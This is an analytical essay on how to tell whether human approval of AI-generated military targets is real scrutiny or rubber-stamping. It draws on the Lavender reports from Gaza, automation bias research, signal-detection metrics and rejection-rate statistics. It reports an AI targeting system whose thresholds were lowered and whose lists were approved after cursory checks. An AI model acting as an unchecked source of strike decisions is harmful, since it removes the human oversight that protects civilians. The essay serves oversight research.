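# Measuring whether human approval of machine targeting recommendations is substantive

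## How does a machine's recommendation become an approved target?

Targeting is the process in which an armed force chooses which people and objects to attack, decides how to attack them and authorises the strike. Several armed forces now do parts of this work with decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the main reported cases, which come from an American programme, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the war in Gaza. A target the system puts forward for human approval is called a nomination, and the person who approves or rejects it is the reviewer.

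Armed forces commonly answer concerns about these systems by saying that a human approves every target. Even when this is true, an outsider learns very little from it, because a reviewer who spends an hour with the evidence leaves the same approval in the file as one who glances at a name and presses a key. Approving a target without a check that could have led to rejection is called rubber-stamping. It is hard to detect from outside, or even from a headquarters in the same building.

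### From data to strike

Nadibaidze and colleagues describe targeting as a cycle that involves various actors, has no fixed duration, and may include designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets. Armed forces divide the cycle differently, but five steps recur.

1. Detection. Satellites, intercepted calls, phone locations and social media supply the raw data, and software searches them for a pattern, such as trucks at a disused building or a person whose contacts resemble those of known fighters. Somebody has chosen the pattern and the threshold at which the software raises a flag. That choice largely settles how many nominations reach the reviewers and how many of them are wrong.
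2. Nomination. The software, or an analyst working with it, puts forward a particular person or place. An analyst can drop the case here.
3. Checking the underlying intelligence. A reviewer goes back to the images, intercepts or reports and asks whether they support the nomination and whether they are still current. A mistaken identity is easiest to catch at this point, since people further along tend to work from a summary.
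4. Legal and civilian-harm review. Staff estimate how many civilians the strike would kill, planners match a weapon to the target, and military lawyers advise on whether the attack would be lawful, including whether the attacker has met the legal duty to verify the target. Any of them may block the strike, or ask for a smaller bomb or a different hour.
5. The commander's approval. An officer with the authority to order the strike approves it, rejects it or sends it back. Fresh information can still stop the attack after that.

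An unnamed Israeli military source described much the same sequence in a September 2026 JNS interview, *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. He said that an intelligence officer other than the analyst verifies the data before anyone plans a strike, that the planners are different people from the analysts, and that legal advisers see both the intelligence and the plan.

"Human approval" may refer to any of these steps, and a refusal at one step is weak evidence about the others. A lawyer who blocks a strike because it would kill too many neighbours may never have asked whether the man in the house was correctly identified. A commander may carefully weigh an attack's military value without questioning the identification. To interpret a claim that a person approved a target, readers therefore need to know who approved it, at which step, and with what information.

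Staffing also limits what the later steps can do. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), a war crimes researcher's attempt to reconcile competing accounts of Israeli targeting, uses the Israeli air force's announcements that it had struck 3,600 targets about 100 hours into the 2023 campaign, or some 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, which he called generous. That comes to about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, if the lawyers did nothing else and every target was new to them. Neither condition is likely to have held, and Elliott acknowledged that the army had probably validated some targets before the war.

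A former military lawyer named Cox replied to the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, and that going without one does not indicate a permissive culture. He said he had taken part in thousands of such reviews, and that his objections had several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. His reply shows that legal review can catch real errors, but it also means that some targets properly pass without it.

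### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and authority may rely too much on the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s from research on automated cockpits. They distinguished errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where people follow the machine's advice despite contradictory information in front of them. A reviewer who approves a wrong nomination despite contrary evidence in the file makes an error of commission.

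In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, the monitoring group Airwars uses a fictional case to show how this might look in targeting. Software gives a man named Christo a score of seven out of ten for membership of the enemy army, which meets the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. She cannot read the dialect of an intercepted message, the duty translator is away, and the posts and phone contacts behind the score are more than anyone could verify in the time. She skips the rest and confirms. The story proves nothing about any real army, but it shows how an analyst can be given a finished score and have to work to find the evidence against it.

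Automation bias and rubber-stamping often occur together, but they have different causes and probably different remedies. In automation bias, a reviewer defers to the machine without noticing, so training or a better screen might help. In rubber-stamping, a reviewer skips the check, perhaps because superiors have said it is unnecessary or because they want more targets by nightfall. The best-known testimony about AI-assisted targeting mostly describes rubber-stamping.

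### The Lavender accounts

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister outlet Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand involvement with AI-generated targets. They said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he typically gave each target about "20 seconds" before authorising a bombing.

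The AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) contains a long copy of the investigation, in which officers describe the procedure. They said engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and people with high enough ratings became potential targets. A senior officer, "B.", said that the number of potential targets peaked at 37,000 and depended on where the army set the threshold, which it lowered on days without enough targets. At times the lower threshold added police officers and civil defence workers to the potential targets. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative".

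About two weeks into the war, by these accounts, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. Based on that result, the army authorised sweeping use of the lists, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had chosen someone.

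The remaining 10 percent is an estimate of the system's base rate of error, the share of its nominations that are wrong before any human review. Applied to 37,000 people, it would mean about 3,700 mistaken nominations, but the estimate is uncertain. If the sample held 300 people, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent by chance alone. A sample drawn at one threshold also cannot establish the error rate at a lower one, where the matches are weaker. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is a broader category than membership of its military wing, so some of the 90 percent may not have been fighters.

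The sample also tested only the machine, so it did not show how many wrong nominations an officer would catch. The officers said very few. Before a strike on a suspected junior militant, they only had to check that the target was male, because the armed wings of the two groups have no women. B. said he could usually tell from a voice. He did dozens of these checks a day and described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

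That procedure could lead to a rejection, but it could catch only one kind of mistake. B. said that the most common error occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. All of those cases would pass the check. The remaining step was to estimate civilian deaths, and it did not include another check of the target's identity. Two of the sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target during the first weeks.

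Some of the officers defended the arrangement. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time, and accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person. So at least part of the reported practice was a deliberate choice to tolerate a known error rate, which is not automation bias.

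### The Israeli reply and the evidence since

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian, which had received the investigation's findings in advance. It denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives, and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that under its directives, analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the legal definitions and the army's own additional restrictions. It also said that its procedures require an assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target.

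The reply and the officers' accounts can both be accurate, because the reply describes what the rules require and the officers described what they did. Elliott reached roughly this conclusion, noting that the army had not explicitly denied the 20-second review. He proposed that tools meant to help analysts had become a means of validation under the pressure of the first weeks. The denial that any such software exists is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a machine that rated people by their likeness to known militants. The lecturer said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. He did not name Lavender, and he too insisted that people make the final decisions.

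*Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) notes that Fortune could not verify the accounts because all the sources were anonymous. The accounts' chronology is also loose. The sources said that general approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, but one of them, "E.", said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. Both may be right if officers were already using the lists informally. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, says that its analyst at first believed such tools played a limited role but came to doubt this after later reporting. It concludes that nobody could fully judge the claims unless the army opened its systems to inspection.

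More testimony has come out since, but very little inspection has taken place. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel, at the Venice film festival. According to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), interviewees described AI-based systems that identified large numbers of low-ranking suspects, whom the army then bombed at home at night. The National's *Naza review* (2026) reported that one of the 24 had helped develop Lavender and admitted he was "uncomfortable" with it. The film adds witnesses but no independent investigator. It shares a reporter with the 2024 article, and because the interviewees are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many of them were also sources for that article.

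The dispute over the film was partly about which steps of targeting its interviewees knew. The military source who spoke to JNS said that they typically knew only the preliminary intelligence stage, and that inclusion in Lavender "does not identify that person as a target". The Guardian, which produced the film, answered on 1 October that the participants included people from intelligence, operations and final authorisation. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece hostile to the film, pointed out that the filmmakers had themselves described most of the witnesses as intelligence officers. But the intelligence stage matters most to the question of rubber-stamping, because later reviewers rely on the identification made there. If officers at that stage checked only for a male voice, a careful lawyer and commander could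 still have been working from the wrong man's file.

The trouble also starts with people. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays an article in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in which veterans said the army had brought untrained reservists into its targeting directorate, where people marked anyone who showed Hamas symbols on Facebook as a target. A reviewer who does not know what good evidence looks like may approve a weak case even after looking at all the evidence.

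### The indicators

The Israeli case is the most fully described, but other armed forces face the same question. The United States military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme for applying machine learning to drone footage. The system, which is promoted for its speed, shows imagery, sensor data and intelligence reports on one screen, where operators can move a detected object through nomination towards a strike.

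Nadibaidze and colleagues ask armed forces to ensure "a qualitatively high level of human judgement" through guidance and training. Five indicators could help measure whether reviewers exercise that judgement: how often they reject nominations, how long they take, what evidence they open, whether an independent second reviewer reaches the same answer, and whether they catch deliberately planted errors.

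The two sides of the Lavender dispute have already used the first two of these as evidence. The officers cited their 20 seconds as proof that nobody was checking. On the army's side, the Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran told interviewers that lawyers and commanders at times reject machine-proposed targets. The source who spoke to JNS said that commanders had cancelled or refused "numerous" strikes, without giving a number.

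The more systematic methods of checking human reviewers come from civilian work. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised organisations to monitor how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. Hospitals have long counted how often doctors dismiss software warnings, and they automatically log who opens which record. In radiology, a second radiologist reads the same scan without knowing the first one's result. Airports add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners stop the bag.

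## What makes an approval substantive rather than a rubber stamp?

An approval is substantive if the reviewer would probably have rejected the recommendation had it been wrong. Suppose software correctly flags a warehouse as a weapons store, and an officer approves a strike on it. Now suppose the same officer, on the same shift, had instead received a file on a warehouse full of flour that the software had flagged by mistake. If the officer would have approved that strike too, the approval of the strike on the real weapons store was a rubber stamp, even though the target was correct.

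The usual official phrases set a lower bar. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* that "human in the loop" sets no qualitative threshold for how much the person has to do. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) liken indiscriminate use of the phrase to corporate greenwashing, since it implies safety while hardly anyone examines what human oversight means. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, comes closer to the test above. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the system's decisions, rather than a "symbolic gesture". It adds that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

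### Conditions for a check, and the check itself

Most advice on oversight lists what a reviewer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise the risk, be in control of their own conduct (so not exhausted or drunk), and want to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the task down further. The relevant information must reach the overseer in time, and the overseer must notice it, read it correctly, have the authority to refuse, and be able to do so in practice.

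Such lists of conditions are useful for finding out why oversight failed, but they are much weaker as evidence that it worked. An officer can have an hour, the full file, ten years' experience and the power to refuse, and still sign without reading because the last two hundred files were fine. One reason Gaube and colleagues mention is that organisations set productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Conversely, a condition that looks essential, such as ample time, may not be, since an experienced image analyst might need only ten seconds to see that a supposed rocket launcher is a combine harvester.

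Sterz and colleagues hold that their four requirements are jointly sufficient, but that is because two of them, knowing enough to recognise the risk and being motivated to act on it, already include most of what an outsider wants to find out. A training certificate does not show that its holder knows enough. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see the same weakness in checklists drawn from the EU's AI Act, which include items such as whether staff have had training or whether there is a stop button. An organisation could tick every item while its overseers caught nothing. As an alternative, they describe watching overseers at work for a set period and counting how often they detect and override bad outputs. They concede that this is expensive and that results may not carry over to other settings.

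### Hard cases

A hurried approval of a correct target is easy to misjudge because nothing goes wrong. If the software is right nine times out of ten, a reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading it will also be right nine times out of ten, and may go weeks without a noticeable mistake. Under the test, all of those approvals are rubber stamps, including the correct ones. A careful reviewer may also occasionally approve a wrong target because the evidence was unusually misleading. The word "probably" in the definition allows such an approval to count as substantive.

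The Lavender officers' habit of listening for a male voice is harder to classify, because its value depends on how nominations go wrong. It would have been an excellent check if most mistakes had involved a woman using a militant's phone, but most involved another man, and the check would not catch those. So an approval is substantive only with respect to particular kinds of error, and an army that doesn't know how its software tends to fail cannot know whether its reviewers are checking for the right thing.

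Suppose a diligent reviewer sees only the system's own evidence, which consists of a phone's contacts, its movements and a score. All of these look the same whether the militant or his brother is carrying the phone, so rereading the file will not reveal a mistaken identity. EDPS notes more generally that a recommendation often rests on earlier steps in which the system has already chosen the relevant data and drawn inferences from it. It would be unfair to call this reviewer a rubber stamp, since the file might have contained some other mistake that a careful reader would catch. But the approval still isn't substantive as regards mistaken identity, and the fault lies with whoever decided what the reviewer would see.

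Finally, a reviewer may see the error but be unable to refuse. EDPS notes that operators sometimes do not override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. As an example of missing authority, it cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set school grades in 2020, because an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. The officer who recognises the flour but signs anyway fails the test, because the test is about rejecting the recommendation, not privately doubting it. More training would not help this officer, who needs rank or protection from superiors.

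### Four outcomes and three rates

Every reviewed nomination ends in one of four ways.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination is wrong | Caught error | Missed error |
| Nomination is right | False rejection | Correct approval |

Here a nomination is wrong if the person or place is not what the nomination claims. A commander may well be right to refuse a correctly identified target because of expected civilian deaths, but that refusal would count as a false rejection in this table. Anyone compiling the figures therefore has to record the reason for each refusal and list such cases separately.

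The detection rate is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct nominations that they reject. An approval is substantive only if the reviewer's detection rate, for the kind of error at issue, is above one half and well above their false-rejection rate. The second condition is needed because a reviewer who rejects 90 percent of files unread has a detection rate of 90 percent and would "probably have rejected" any wrong nomination, but would probably have rejected any correct one too. The nominations such a reviewer approves are no more reliable than the original pile.

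Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into one number. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Imagine that each file arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong nominations tend to arouse more than right ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects every file whose suspicion exceeds some cut-off. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d' is zero the curves coincide, and the reviewer cannot tell wrong from right at all. The formula is

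d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

where z converts a percentage into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes about −1.64.

Papers define hits and false alarms differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, counts rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit and rejecting a sound one as a false alarm, as in the formula above. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. Both conventions give the same d'.

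### Reviewers A, B and C

Suppose the system makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. The Lavender officers reported this 10 percent error rate; the other figures are illustrative. Three reviewers each handle the whole set. Reviewer A checks the files and rejects 70 of the 100 wrong nominations and 45 of the 900 right ones. Reviewer B approves everything without checking. Reviewer C also doesn't check, but rejects 115 files at random, on average 11.5 wrong ones and 103.5 right ones.

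| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 11.5% | 0% | 11.5% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 0% | 11.5% |
| False-rejection rate | 5% | 0% | 11.5% |
| Nominations approved | 885 | 1,000 | 885 |
| Share of approved list that is wrong | 3.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d') | about 2.2 | undefined | 0 |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 92.5% | 90% | 80.8% |

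Reviewers A and C reject the same number of files, but only A's rejections do any good. A's approved list contains 30 mistakes, against 88 or 89 on C's, but A also rejects 45 genuine targets. A commander might consider that loss too high or trivial, but it has to be reported in any assessment of A's checking.

Reviewer B's d' is undefined because the formula breaks down when a rate is exactly zero. A standard correction adds half a case to each count of responses and one case to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell an AI teammate from a human one, uses this correction. With 100 wrong nominations and 900 right ones, it would give B a d' of about 0.7, a modest ability to tell them apart, even though B rejected no files. The 0.7 comes entirely from the unequal size of the two groups.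 For a reviewer like B, it is better to report the two zeros and leave d' out.

Sensitivity also has to be kept separate from the cut-off, which the theory calls the criterion. Suppose Reviewer A's d' stays at 2.2, but a superior presses for more targets, so A rejects a file only when suspicion is very strong. With a false-rejection rate of 1 percent, A would catch about 44 of the 100 wrong nominations and reject 5 percent of all files. If the superior instead became nervous about mistakes, and A's false-rejection rate rose to 20 percent, A would catch about 91 and reject 27 percent. A's skill is the same in both cases, but under pressure for targets A would approve more than half of the wrong nominations, and the approvals would no longer be substantive.

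*Beyond Accuracy* treats d' and the criterion as competing explanations of the same behaviour. If an AI shows a long list of the steps behind its recommendation, the overseer might become gullible, which would lower d'. Or the overseer might find more to doubt and reject more recommendations, including correct ones, which would move the criterion. A rise in rejections after a software change could therefore mean that reviewers are checking better, or only that they have become warier.

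### What research on "appropriate reliance" adds

Researchers who study how people use AI advice work with much the same table. They call reliance appropriate when a person follows correct advice and disregards incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure it. The review uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, so the over-reliance rate is one minus the detection rate, and the under-reliance rate is the false-rejection rate. It finds that two common measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they change their minds after seeing its answer, do not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

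Plain accuracy was the most common measure in their sample, used in 16 of the 22 studies, but it would be a poor choice for targeting. Reviewer B scores 90 percent on accuracy, only 2.5 points behind A and well ahead of C, because nearly all the nominations were right to begin with. Accuracy also gives wrongly rejecting a fighter the same weight as wrongly approving a civilian as a target.

About half the studies use a newer pair of measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The person first judges the case alone, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which someone who was initially wrong switches to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which someone who was initially right keeps their answer when the AI's is wrong. For a targeting reviewer, relative self-reliance would separate two failures that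 a low detection rate does not distinguish. A reviewer who abandons a sound first judgement for the machine's shows automation bias, while one whose first judgement was also mistaken probably lacked the evidence or the skill.

A nomination arrives with the machine's answer attached, so there is no earlier human judgement to compare with it. To get one, an army would have to make reviewers record a decision before they saw the system's conclusion, at least in a sample of cases. Many of those cases would still be uninformative because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision and the AI's advice already agree.

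Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person kept the correct answer 80 percent of the time. Those two figures imply a d' of only about 0.4, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they usually erred by rejecting good advice. The Lavender officers described the opposite error. Procedure probably explains much of the difference, since the people in these datasets had already formed their own view, while an officer shown a name and a score has not. The 80 percent is therefore not a sound estimate of the share of wrong targets that officers stop.

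Berger and colleagues also tried an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than having people decide with the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. On those cases, the tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. People and machines tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so a missed error sometimes reflects a hard case rather than a lazy reviewer.

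Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and none of this work tested reviewers under the pressures of war. The findings still suggest that explanations are no substitute for checking. Raees and Papangelis report that showing people the features or examples behind an AI's answer, or how uncertain the AI was, had no effect on appropriate reliance, while measures that made people think harder or seek a second opinion helped.

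### Why the test needs stand-ins in war

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which nominations were wrong. A researcher running an experiment knows this, but an army often doesn't. A strike can destroy the phones and papers, and kill the witnesses, that would have shown who was in the house, and the attacker may be unable to reach the site afterwards. Analysts who go back to the intercepts that produced a nomination are likely to repeat its mistake. After a rejection, the army may move on without learning whether the person was a fighter, which leaves the "rejects" column of the table blank. Sometimes the parties also disagree about what makes a nomination correct, such as whether affiliation with Hamas is enough.

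Learning later whether a target was genuine does not fully solve the problem. An investigator who establishes that one target was genuine still doesn't know what the reviewer would have done with a false one. Only a pattern over many decisions can show that, and each reviewer will have few confirmed wrong nominations to judge by. If ten came to light and the reviewer had stopped seven, the reviewer's long-run detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

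Judging the reviewers therefore means relying on the five indicators. The rejection rate is the easiest for an army to produce, since it only requires counting refusals, but it is the same for Reviewers A and C.

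## What does the rate of rejected recommendations show?

The rejection rate is the number of nominations that reviewers turn down divided by the number they receive. An army could publish it without naming any targets. A rate of 1 percent could mean that nobody was checking, as critics would claim, or that the software was good, as the army would claim. The rate also depends on what the army chose to count.

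### What counts as a rejection

Reviewers can do more than approve or refuse a nomination. They can return it for newer imagery, refer it to a senior officer, postpone it, or approve the strike with a smaller bomb. Suppose that out of 1,000 nominations, reviewers refuse 20, return 60 to the analysts, postpone 40, and alter 80 before approving them. An army could accurately report a rejection rate of 2 percent by counting only outright refusals, or 20 percent by counting everything except unaltered approvals.

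Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard format for logging such decisions when people and AI systems work together. It records approvals, rejections, abstentions and escalations as separate entries. When a reviewer approves an altered version, an optional flag records whether the reviewer refined the same decision or substituted a different one. Targeting needs this distinction because moving an attack to a quieter hour leaves the nomination intact, while moving the aim point to the house next door means that the nomination was wrong and the reviewer caught it. The second change should count as a rejection even though a strike went ahead.

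Files returned to the analysts are harder to classify. If the analysts find a newer image and the file is then approved, the reviewer may have checked very carefully, yet the figures will show no rejection. If the analysts let the file lapse, the return was effectively a rejection. Telling these cases apart requires tracking each returned file to its final outcome.

### A court that approves almost everything

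The rejection rate also depends on the step at which the army measures it. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a well-documented comparison. Its eleven federal judges take turns deciding, in secret, whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers. Press reports often cited an approval rate above 99 percent as a sign that the court refused nothing.

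Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the US Senate that this rate covered only final applications. The government normally sends a draft at least a week ahead. The court's lawyers question it, often by telephone, and write an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty, who then signals whether approval is likely. The government can add information, narrow its request or drop it before filing a final version. Applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps go through similar drafts, and Walton noted that judges had refused only 5 of 13,593 between 2008 and 2012.

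In a second letter, Walton gave the court's own count for July to September 2013. The court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in the government's information or in the powers granted in 24.4 percent of matters. He left out typographical corrections, but admitted that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call". The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the data was "practically useless" without a sense of what the court was objecting to.

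The official figures still use both ways of counting. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance, modifying the orders in eight of them. The same document also gives the courts' count, which starts from the drafts and includes physical searches. Of 257 proposed applications, judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 entirely. The refusal rate was therefore zero at the final stage, but 39 percent of proposed applications were modified or denied at least in part.

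Even the fuller count leaves out cases where the court made the government supply more facts to show that the target really is a foreign agent, if the order itself stayed the same. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes these statistics, counts a modification only if the wording of the proposed order changes, for example to shorten a wiretap by a month. An army that copied this rule would record changes to the weapon or time of a strike but not a reviewer's demands for better proof of identity. Walton's 24.4 percent did include changes to the government's information, so it isn't comparable with the later figures.

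Changes also do not prove that the judges caught the errors that mattered. DOJ OIG (2021), the inspector general's office at the US Justice Department, examined 29 applications that the court had approved. It found over 400 breaches of the FBI's Woods Procedures, which require agents to document support for every factual claim, with at least one breach in every application. The department told the court of 209 errors, four of which it considered material. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, described the mistakes as mostly technical and noted that none had affected a ruling, so the audit does little to show that the court approved false cases. But the judges worked from the applications while the supporting files stayed with the FBI, and close questioning of a summary can change much of it without revealing that the underlying evidence is missing.

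The comparison also favours the court because government lawyers learn what the judges dislike and stop asking for it. Targeting software does not adjust to a reviewer's objections unless somebody retrains it or changes its settings, so an army with a near-zero rejection rate cannot simply claim that it filters out weak cases before review. It would have to show where it does so and how many it removes.

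### An accurate system or an absent reviewer

Even when the counting rules are clear, the rejection rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its mistakes reviewers reject, and how many good recommendations they reject.

Rejection rate = (base rate of error × detection rate) + (share of correct nominations × false-rejection rate)

Reviewer A, the careful one, rejects 70 percent of wrong nominations and 5 percent of correct ones. When 100 nominations in 1,000 are wrong, A's rejection rate is 11.5 percent. If engineers improve the software until only 10 in 1,000 are wrong and A stays just as careful, A rejects 7 wrong nominations and about 50 correct ones, and the rate halves to about 5.7 percent.

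| Wrong nominations per 1,000 | A's rejection rate | Share of A's rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.0% | 22% |
| 100 | 11.5% | 39% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 58% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 88% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 100% |

The last column shows a problem for any army whose software improves. Nearly nine in ten of the nominations A refuses are now genuine targets, and a commander who notices will be tempted to tell A to be less strict or to drop the review. The rejection rate doesn't help the commander decide, because it doesn't separate the seven wrong nominations A refused from the 50 correct ones.

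The rejection rate would also fall to 5.7 percent if the software never improved and A got tired, catching 35 of the 100 wrong nominations and refusing 22 of the 900 correct ones. A's approved list would then contain 65 mistakes, rather than the 3 it contains with the better software. Someone who watched only the rate could not tell the two cases apart.

The surveillance court's statistics are a real example of this ambiguity. Judges modified or denied, wholly or in part, 26 percent of applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. These counts are consistent with stricter judges, weaker applications, or a change in what the government asked for.

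The rejection rate is more useful if somebody has separately estimated the system's error rate. Reviewers cannot have caught more wrong nominations than they rejected in total. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject 2 percent of all nominations, they caught at most a fifth of the mistakes. Substantive approval requires reviewers to stop at least half of the wrong nominations, so the rejection rate has to be at least half the error rate.

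Outsiders can apply this to Lavender by asking how many recommendations reviewers refused on grounds of identity. By the officers' figures of some 37,000 people and a 10 percent error rate, reviewers would have had to make at least 1,850 such refusals to catch half the mistakes, if every case had come before them. The JNS source's "numerous" cancelled or refused strikes don't answer the question, because they may include strikes cancelled for other reasons, such as children being nearby. The 10 percent came from a small sample, so the minimum could be anywhere from roughly 1,300 to 2,400. Even so, a total of a few hundred would mean that reviewers caught fewer than half the mistakes. A total above the minimum would not show that they caught half, because a reviewer who refuses files at random, like Reviewer C, can reach any total.

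### Fixed alarm thresholds

Some guidance for organisations sets a rejection rate below which managers should worry. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* sets it at 5 percent, on the grounds that a rate that stays lower, where one would expect some disagreement, may mean people are rubber-stamping recommendations instead of exercising independent judgement. It acknowledges that a low rate could also mean the AI is highly accurate.

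A 5 percent minimum rejection rate suits a system that is wrong one time in ten. For other systems, it can flag good reviewers and pass poor ones. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of mistakes and wrongly refuses only 2 percent of good nominations is better than A. But if the software is wrong one time in a hundred, this reviewer will reject only 2.7 percent of files and be flagged. Another reviewer catches only 20 percent of mistakes, wrongly refuses the same 2 percent of good nominations, and works with software that is wrong three times in ten. That reviewer rejects 7.4 percent of files and passes, although more than a quarter of the approved targets are wrong.

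European and British regulators have been more cautious about numbers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that organisations track how often staff override a system and how many errors they detect, but sets no level for either. In *Human review*, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides. Tracking both overrides and detected errors, as the EDPS suggests, avoids the worst of the problem with relying on override rates alone, but it requires an organisation to know which outputs were wrong.

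A high rejection rate can also count against a system. EDPS advises that software which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until its owner has dealt with the risks. Shahid and colleagues give a sample rule under which an AI agent may move to a stage with less supervision only if reviewers' override and rejection rates stay below set maximums. They let each organisation set the maximums and warn that overrides are not automatically correct, because reviewers can be rushed or biased. Both ideas make sense as tests of software, but they give anyone who wants the software in service a reason to prefer reviewers who reject very little, while a minimum threshold gives reviewers a reason to reject something.

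### Breaking the rate down

A headquarters could learn more from its own logs than from a single rejection rate for a whole army, most simply by comparing reviewers. If a supervisor assigns files at random, each reviewer gets roughly the same share of wrong nominations, so the software's accuracy cannot explain a large difference between their rejection rates. Suppose four reviewers each reject between 9 and 13 percent of their files, and a fifth rejects 1 percent. If 10 percent of the nominations are wrong, the fifth reviewer has caught at most a tenth of the mistakes.

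The comparison can mislead when each reviewer has handled only a few files. A reviewer as careful as A has about a 9 percent chance of refusing none of 20 files, but practically no chance of refusing none of 100. The comparison also fails if the supervisor gives the hardest files to the best officers, as a sensible supervisor might, and it can't detect carelessness if all five reviewers are equally careless.

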